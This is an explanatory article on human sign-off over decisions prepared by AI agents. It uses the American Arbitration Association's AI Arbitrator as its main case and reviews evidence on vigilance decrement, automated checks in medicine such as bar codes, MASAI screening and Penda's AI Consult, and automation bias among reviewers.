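# Human sign-off on decisions prepared by AI agents: escalation, audit trails and automation bias

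## What is a person signing when AI agents prepared the case?

Human sign-off is an arrangement in which a computer system prepares a decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. Hospitals and public offices have worked this way for decades, but the older software usually supplied one item, such as a risk score or a mark on an X-ray, and the person did the rest. AI agents can do more, because they carry out a task in many steps, such as searching, reading and drafting, without instruction at each step. Several agents together can collect the evidence, weigh it and write out the full decision, so a nearly finished document reaches the signer, the person whose approval makes the decision final. The evidence, summaries and recommendation that the agents hand over make up the case file.

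The value of the signature depends on what the signer sees, how long they have, and who else has checked the material. One organisation has published these details for a working system.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. Two parties agree that a neutral person will decide their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit founded in 1926, administers such cases. In November 2025 it opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes argued entirely on documents (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both sides must opt in; otherwise, the case follows the traditional process. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025),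 a law firm's briefing, explains that the restriction to documents is meant to exclude cases that depend on whether a witness is believable.

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on past construction awards. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a second law firm's briefing, reports more than 1,500 awards; the lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, writing in Law360 (2025), report about 1,400. Experts then labelled further examples, and construction lawyers spent part of 2025 testing the outputs. The human arbitrators who sign come from the AAA's own roster, so some of them may share the habits of thought in the awards used for training, which could make a doubtful step in a draft harder for them to notice.

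Mayer Brown describes the software as a "multi-agent architecture". The AAA denies that the tool is an autonomous agent, since a human always decides the case. These descriptions can both be correct, because the software does long stretches of work between human interventions and a person still has to sign.

Suppose a subcontractor claims $60,000 from a general contractor for extra excavation. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor pays $2,500 to file, and the contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. The subcontractor then has ten business days to submit a written statement, exhibits and legal authority. The contractor has ten business days to answer, and the subcontractor has another ten to reply. The software and the human arbitrator use only these submissions.

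The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and builds a timeline. The parties check and comment on the summaries. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, and a party can object to the choice, for example because of bias.

After that, the software sets out the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses each one, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award, according to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's web page for the service. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. For ten business days afterwards, a party may ask for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot reopen the decision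 itself.

The parties are good at checking the summaries because they know their own case and stand to lose money if the software misstates it. But only the arbitrator reads the reasoning before it becomes binding, normally within a week.

There is little evidence on how well the system performs. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises resolution 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% lower, but its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, and credited them to "early testing". Akin Gump also reports a projection of 30 to 45 days per case instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40–50%, which does not match the advertised 20–25%. None of these figures measures whether the awards are correct. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not yet produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both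 sides have to agree to use it.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has nevertheless expanded the service, which now accepts commercial as well as construction disputes, according to its web page. The AAA's *Release Notes* of July 2026 restrict the service to claims for money and exclude binding arbitration in California. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA expects to move eventually into consumer and employment law. Disputes in those fields are often between an individual and a company, and the individual may be less able to check a summary than a contractor with a lawyer.

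### The sequence from evidence to record

Most systems that prepare decisions for signature go through some version of the same stages, though they may merge or skip a few.

| Stage | What happens in general | What happens in the AAA arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Agents or people collect the evidence | The parties collect it and submit it |
| Summarising | Agents condense the evidence | The software writes summaries and a timeline, and the parties comment |
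| Arguing | Agents or people make the case for rival outcomes | The parties argue in writing, and the software analyses the issues |
| Recommending | Agents propose an outcome with reasons | The software drafts an award |
| Escalating | A case that meets a set condition goes to a human, or to a more senior one | Every case goes to an arbitrator, and the AAA can take an unsuitable case off the platform |
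| Signing | The signer approves, changes or rejects the proposal | The arbitrator edits and signs the award |
| Recording | The system preserves how the outcome came about | The platform stores case documents, and the award contains brief reasoning |

The first and third stages of the arbitration are an easy setting because two opponents gather the evidence, and each has a reason to point out what the other left out. An agent that assembles a file on a benefits claim or a medical referral may have no opponent. The signer then sees what the agent found but has no simple way to learn what it missed.

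Recording is the weakest stage in the published rules. An audit trail is a record, made during the work, that lets others reconstruct how someone reached a decision. The AAA's software may well keep one internally, but the rules do not require anyone to record what the arbitrator changed in the draft. A party can obtain only documents that the AAA considers neither privileged nor confidential, and the parties agree never to call the arbitrator to testify. A losing party therefore cannot tell from the final award whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

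### Approving, monitoring and auditing

Signing every case is only one way for people to oversee a system. In the AAA arbitration, a person must approve each draft before it becomes an award, so if the number of drafts doubles, reviewers must spend twice as long reading or give each draft half as much attention.

A monitor, by contrast, watches as the system's decisions take effect by themselves and steps in when something looks wrong. For example, a bank might let software approve refunds and have an employee who can freeze them. This takes far less labour, but a mistake that nobody notices goes through. The AAA combines the signature with a power of this kind, letting its staff or the arbitrator intervene at any point to review or direct the software.

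Auditors read a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. If 20 of 1,000 awards are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain one wrong award on average, and has about a 35% chance of containing none. Auditing is useful for finding patterns, such as a system that keeps misreading one contract clause. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), a note on safeguards, the association evaluates its software for reliability and bias. Auditing does little for the parties to a wrong award, because by the time of the audit the arbitrator can no longer change the result.

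### What people expect of a signature

The most obvious purpose of a signature is to catch errors. The American Arbitration Association gives this task to the human arbitrator, who must find and correct any deficiencies before issuing the award. The association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 commentary in favour of the experiment, concedes that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp awards, but replies that they will know they are part of something important and will be "extra vigilant". That may hold for the first awards, but the argument is weaker for the five-hundredth, when the novelty has gone.

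A signature also assigns responsibility to the signer. Andrew Barton, the AAA vice president in charge of the project, told Akin Gump that "a human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". That responsibility does not include legal liability, because parties who use the rules agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything done or left undone in the case. The AAA's ordinary arbitration rules also exclude arbitrators' liability, so the exclusion is not specific to cases prepared by AI. The arbitrator still has their name on the award and a professional reputation at stake, and the AAA can disqualify an arbitrator who lacks diligence. Signers in other fields can have much heavier legal duties.

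Finally, a signature gives the people affected a decision made by a human. Pipkin, who tested the system as a member of the AAA's construction panel, writes in *From Skeptic to Steward* that the arbitrator's review and signature are a source of confidence that an experienced human is still involved in the outcome. The New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitral awards, applies to awards "made by arbitrators", and Akin Gump warn that a losing party could argue that a machine's draft does not qualify. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect challenges to depend on whether the human exercised independent judgment. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a decision in Canada has already set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the text contains no glaring mistakes. The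 AAA's own wording does not settle how much the human must contribute. Its website says that only the human decides, but its rules have the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI.

A design can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If an arbitrator signs a correct draft after two minutes, the result is right and a named person is accountable for it, but the losing party has hardly had a human decision. An anonymous team that corrects drafts before release would catch errors, but nobody would be accountable for the ones it missed. An arbitrator who discards the draft and decides alone gives the parties a fully human decision, though possibly a worse one than the draft.

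Software faults can also undo a good design. The AAA's process requires arbitrators to give feedback on key issues, but until the July 2026 release, the software allowed them to move on to the amounts of an award before they had done so.

### Automation bias and the errors it produces

Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will turn from independent adjudicators into reviewers of a machine's output, and links this to automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. An arbitrator who never opens the site diaries but accepts an AI draft's finding that the contractor caused a delay shows this bias, even if the finding is true. Experimenters have measured the tendency in several professions. It does harm only when the output is wrong or incomplete, and the harm takes two forms.

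An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, the software's list of key issues might leave out a letter in which the subcontractor agreed to do the extra digging for free. An arbitrator who never opens the exhibit would then award the $60,000.

A person makes a commission error when they act on wrong automated advice. For example, a draft award applies a notice deadline from a superseded version of the contract, and the arbitrator signs it, dismissing a valid claim.

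The AAA's list of known faults in July 2026 included some that could lead to both. In some cases the analysis of key issues did not appear, so an arbitrator who relied on it would have nothing to prompt a closer look. In others the case highlights page could wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement, and an arbitrator who believed it would ignore one side's argument. The AAA asked users who encountered these faults to contact it so that staff could confirm that the arbitrator had everything.

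Two rates measure how well a signer reviews recommendations. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the signer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of right recommendations that the signer changes to wrong ones. Suppose 10 of 100 draft awards are wrong and an arbitrator corrects six of them, which is a catch rate of 60%. If the arbitrator also makes three of the 90 correct drafts wrong, seven wrong awards go out instead of ten. If the arbitrator makes seven of them wrong, eleven wrong awards go out, one more than if the drafts had been issued without review.

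## Which errors of inattention does automation reduce?

Even a competent, diligent signer can miss a mistake, because attention fades during long, repetitive work and people tend to overlook things they rarely see. Software is not subject to fatigue, so automated checks can catch some of what people miss. Researchers have measured this benefit mainly in medicine, where the evidence that automated checks reduce errors is much stronger than the evidence that they improve patients' health.

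### Why attentive people miss things

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more of them as a flight went on. In 1943 the air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white surface, one step each second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. There were 12 jumps every 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred, and sessions lasted one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break between them (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more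 slowly for the rest of the two hours, but the half-hour break restored it fully.

In Mackworth's clock test, urging people to try harder did little. He told one group that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this made no difference. Another group's performance rose sharply after a telephone message an hour in urged them to try harder. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute that improvement to the interruption, since urging people to be attentive had no effect by itself. Feedback on performance also helped. These results give little support to the American Arbitration Association's hope that its arbitrators will be extra vigilant.

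Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the decline. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting one, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate also consider a simpler explanation, that people stop looking for a while. Late in a long file, an arbitrator could fail to see a wrong date, see it but decide that it is probably nothing, or turn the page without reading it.

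Reading a file is more varied than watching a pointer, though, and variety may protect the reader from a decline in attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed signals. The clock test more closely resembles the work of an official who approves hundreds of short, similar cases in a row.

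People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) gave people a simulated airport baggage screening task and varied how many bags contained a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when the share fell from 50% to 1%. Training does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that expert readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

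In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that worked was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

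These results matter more as agents improve, because the errors reviewers need to catch become rarer. Suppose an agent that used to get ten drafts in 100 wrong now gets one wrong, while the reviewer's miss rate doubles from 30% to 60% because wrong drafts have become so unusual. Wrong outcomes then fall from three in 100 to 0.6. They would have fallen to 0.3 if the miss rate had stayed at 30%.

### Bar codes on hospital medication

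Hospitals have long used a simple machine check against this kind of slip. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software warns of any mismatch with the order. *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* gives estimates that 34% of adverse drug events in hospitals occur while staff are giving the drug, and that staff catch fewer than 2% of these before they finish.

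Poon and colleagues (2010) compared hospital units before and after they adopted bar codes. Errors unrelated to timing fell by 41%, and potential adverse drug events, meaning errors that could have injured someone, fell by 51%. These figures measure errors, not injuries, so they do not establish that fewer patients were harmed.

Results elsewhere vary widely. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that bar codes reduce errors of drug, dose, patient and route but have little effect on timing, as one would expect, because scanning a packet does not help a busy nurse reach the bedside on time. *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors* describes a small trial on a 30-bed respiratory ward, where an apparent fall in errors was no longer statistically significant once the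 researchers adjusted for other differences.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In breast screening, tired experts search for cancers that appear in few mammograms. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram because one may miss something, and the programme then has to settle any disagreement between them. Both readings take the time of specialists who are in short supply.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of that second reading. It randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, to either standard double reading or screening with AI. According to Lund University, software in the AI group gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

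*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health, 2026) reports early results of a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected. It was harder to determine what happened to the women whose screening found nothing. Some women in this group are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening is due, which is called an interval cancer. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, while others were too small to see or had not yet formed.

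*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI made the rate more than 20% worse, and it narrowly ruled that out.

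Sensitivity improved without an increase in false alarms. Radiologists in the AI group found 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of the follow-up, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

It is less certain that the women were better off. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers than double reading, but that only about 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced in that time. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment, but others may have had tumours that would never have troubled them. The gain in sensitivity held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is mildly reassuring because confined cancers are more likely to be harmless. The January 2026 results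 do not include deaths.

This is a strong result for a tool of its generation. Radiologists did much less reading and found more cancers at screening, with no statistically detectable increase in missed cancers. But the trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so its results can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks on the image and how much from sending risky scans to two readers.

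### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

While examining an infant in Nairobi, a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. She told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed it on any other day, and she credited an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Clinical officers have three years of training and a supervised internship. They provide much of Kenya's primary care and often have no senior colleague to ask.

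The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a chain of clinics. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, a language model reviews the record so far. It returns a green tick if it finds no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it. Both studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models now outperform.

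*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda, which runs the clinics, assigned clinicians within each clinic effectively at random. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Errors remained very common even with the tool, as the published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

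The largest gain was in history-taking, where errors are often omissions, such as a question nobody asked. Some of the other gains probably came from giving clinicians knowledge they lacked, so not every avoided error should be counted as a lapse of attention.

Several features of the study weaken its results somewhat. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The physicians saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could raise their scores without much change in care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain that difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

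In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial of the same tool at 16 Penda clinics in 2025, with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients; 52 clinicians used the tool and 51 worked without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

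Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's records found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, much as Korom and colleagues had. But Agweyu and colleagues found no difference on specific tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or recognising malnutrition in children. The records can have improved even though patients' outcomes did not. Few treatments failed in either group, so the trial could have detected only a large benefit, and Penda already audited its clinicians closely, which left less for the tool to correct. Still, patients at Penda should not expect AI Consult to make their recovery noticeably quicker.

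### What the successful checks share

| Check | Cases covered | What the software looks for | How the result reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar codes | Every dose that the nurse scans | A mismatch between the order, the drug and the patient | A warning when there is a mismatch |
| MASAI screening | Every mammogram in the AI group | Signs of cancer in the image | One or two readers according to risk, with suspicious areas marked |
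| AI Consult | Every visit that the clinician documents | Missing steps and unsafe choices | A pop-up for serious concerns and an optional notice for moderate ones |

All of these checks run without anyone having to suspect a problem, which matters because a person whose attention has lapsed does not know it and so will not ask for help. Penda learned this from the first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button and was used in about 60% of visits. Bar codes also have gaps, since some packets carry no readable label.

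The checks also work best where someone can verify the answer quickly. A nurse can look again at a wristband, a radiologist can examine the marked part of an image, and a clinician can take a temperature that is missing from the notes. It is harder to settle whether a diagnosis is right, and Penda's own raters disagreed. In the construction arbitration, software could reliably check that the sums in a draft award add up, that the summary mentions every exhibit, and that the draft quotes the version of the contract in force at the time. Such checks cannot determine whether the contractor behaved reasonably.

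A check is more useful if it does not just repeat the person's reasoning. Bar-code software compares the packet with the order regardless of how confident the nurse is. MASAI's software scores the image before any radiologist forms a view, but the radiologists then see its marks, so their reading is not independent of it. AI Consult depends more on the person, because it can review only what the clinician has written down. If Njeri had never placed the stethoscope on the infant's chest, the record would have contained no whoosh to interpret. The tool offsets this limitation by staying unobtrusive unless it detects a concern, and consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without it.

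These examples all come from medicine, but data analysts who used an agent also had a lower rate of serious flaws in their work, which suggests that the benefit extends further. In the wards and the Kenyan clinics, a person makes the decision and software looks for slips. Most sign-off systems divide the work differently. An arbitrator who signs an AI draft, for example, has to look for an occasional error in work that is mostly right. Mackworth and Wolfe found that people do this kind of task badly, so some of the checking of a case file is better left to separate software, so that the signer can concentrate on matters of judgment.

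### When people ignore the alerts

Alerts are useful only if someone acts on them, and people tend to disregard them after too many have proved false or trivial. Penda encountered this problem, known as alert fatigue, as soon as clinicians began testing AI Consult. Early versions raised red alerts whenever the patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were often justified, but clinicians with full waiting rooms could not have resolved them all, so Penda relaxed the threshold for histories and kept it strict for missing vital signs such as temperature. A software fault also triggered another review of the unfinished notes each time a clinician acknowledged a pop-up, which could produce a string of inappropriate alerts.

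Good thresholds alone did not get clinicians to resolve more alerts. Korom and colleagues found that in the first month after the launch, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the control group, where the software ran without showing clinicians its alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in that month, a change that chance could explain. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits, and the 13% reduction in treatment errors dates from this later period. Clinicians also began to make fewer of the mistakes that set off red alerts, although Agweyu and colleagues caution that long reliance on such tools could erode skill.

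False alarms do not explain all of the neglect. In the later trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Timing may be part of the reason. Penda had noticed earlier that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and that clinicians found it awkward to take back advice they had just given.

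The rarer an agent's errors are, the fewer false alarms a checking program can raise before reviewers start to ignore its alerts. Penda largely avoided this problem because mistakes in its clinics were so common that most red alerts pointed to a real one: the physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where the treatment alert stayed red. Suppose instead that only 10 of 1,000 draft awards are wrong, and that a checking program flags nine of them along with 10% of the correct ones. The arbitrators then receive 108 alerts, of which 99 are false, and will soon learn to click past them. If the program flags only 1% of the correct drafts, about half of its alerts are right.

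The absence of an alert can also mislead clinicians. The physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment. A clinician who reads the tick as clearance and stops looking will make omission errors.

Pressure to respond to alerts carries the opposite risk, that clinicians will make commission errors by following bad advice. Penda ranked its clinicians by how many red alerts they left unresolved, so a clinician who obeyed every alert would have had a perfect score even when the advice was wrong. Experts in the later trial judged about 4% of the red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

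## When do reviewers accept a machine's mistake?

The clinicians at Penda often ignored correct advice, but reviewers can also follow advice that is wrong. How often they do so is hard to measure in ordinary work, because nobody has a list of the wrong recommendations. Most researchers therefore plant errors in a machine's output and count how many the reviewers correct.

### How a wrong output gets past a reviewer

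An AI agent might draft an arbitration award using a notice deadline from an earlier version of the contract. The arbitrator may never open the current contract, because the draft already gives a deadline. They may also read the current clause without noticing that its deadline is different, or notice the difference and assume there is a reason for it. Experiments with automated aids have found signs of all three behaviors.

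In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that people accept a machine's mistakes mainly because of where their attention goes. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever a reliable machine seems to be handling, so they rely on its output instead of searching for themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens to experts as well as novices and to teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

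If this account is right, it is hard to prove from a log that a signer did the work. The log can show that the arbitrator opened the contract, but it would be the same whether they read the clause carefully or looked at it without taking it in.

### Students and pilots with automated aids

Much of the later research builds on an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. In it, 80 students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button, and the aid announced the event and which button to press. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction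 six times. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so a student who checked them could have found every error.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Unlike the 41%, the 65% has no baseline, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow.

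These students thought the aid was fallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Their doubts did not lead them to check it each time. Students who felt that it let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66.

The aid still helped overall, by the simulator's scoring. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because they did much better on the 88 events where it worked. But the higher total would have mattered little if the events the aid got wrong had been the dangerous ones.

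Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a similar test in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

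Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. Her team also suspected that people slack off when they share a task with a computer, as they do in a group, and that they treat the computer as an authority. The magazine suggested that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own grasp of the situation before they doubt the machine. The same would apply to an arbitrator who has read the draft award but only skimmed the exhibits.

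A gauge in Skitka's flight simulator returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away could easily miss the abnormal reading. In desk work, by contrast, an arbitrator can go back to an exhibit as often as they like. Experiments in medicine come closer to desk work.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

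| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists replaced with the correct rating. Even the very experienced radiologists, who did best, accepted the wrong suggestion or chose another wrong rating more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also more strongly influenced by suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

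The middle column implies that radiologists in every group changed nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions to wrong ratings. At these rates, an inexperienced radiologist given 12 wrong suggestions and 28 right ones would correct about two of the wrong ones and make about six of the right ones wrong. A very experienced radiologist would correct between five and six and make five wrong. The radiologists departed from the machine's suggestions fairly often, but they were poor at telling when to do so.

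It is less clear how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The researchers did not compare these ratings with the radiologists' performance without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment*. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate correctly even without AI.

A smaller study from 2026 includes the missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final analysis. Median sensitivity on those cancers was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. The tool's only error on these images was to leave the cancer unmarked, but the readers then missed cancers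 they had previously found.

Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These changes look too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points alone. Many readers probably looked at the cancer without noticing it, or judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it.

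In the 14 cases where the tool raised a false alarm by marking healthy tissue, the readers correctly cleared the images 39% of the time with the tool, compared with 21% without it. The tool displayed a suspicion score beside each mark, so a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where the scores were 35%, 35% and 10%, six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on their own, but only two did so with the tool. Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to call anything cancer in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms even without automation bias. Automation bias better explains why they looked less, but ten readers are too few to settle the matter.

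### Physicians making diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied diagnosis, a broader task than reading an image. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

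Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. About 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians.

These averages cover all six cases, and only three were contaminated. If the physicians matched the other group on the three clean cases, their first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the contaminated ones, roughly 29 points below the other group. They would still have caught a larger share of the errors than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

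The trial also cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. The comparison group received correct recommendations for the same three cases, so it would probably have scored higher even if the other group had ignored the errors. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. The trial cannot show whether the course helped either, because every participant had taken it. It does show that physicians with 20 hours of training could still be misled by advice they had chosen to consult.

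*Black Box Warning*, a review on language models in infectious disease, summarises an older study of automated heart tracings in which the errors arose in ordinary practice rather than being planted. It reports that clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and that 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. The clinicians corrected most of the errors, perhaps because they could check the diagnosis against the tracing fairly quickly.

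A reviewer who accepts a wrong output may still learn from the outcome. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 105 physicians and a fictitious disease. The physicians saw 60 imaginary patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered.

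The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. They gave it 69.5 for patients with the high label and 51 for those with the low label.

Part of the reason is that physicians who followed the label saw little evidence against it. A typical physician left only about three of the 30 patients with the high label untreated, far too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug. They left about 13 of the others untreated, and their estimate for that group was almost exactly right. Signers face the same difficulty. An official who approves every recommended refusal of a benefit never finds out how the refused applicants would have used the money.

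A lack of comparisons cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. This time the physicians left about 19 of the 30 patients with the low label untreated, so they had plenty of evidence that the drug was useless. They still rated its effectiveness at 47 for patients with the low label and 68 for patients with the high label.

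Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been validated. In a real clinic they would also have had the patient's history and other signs. These points excuse their early decisions better than the final ratings they gave after 60 patients.

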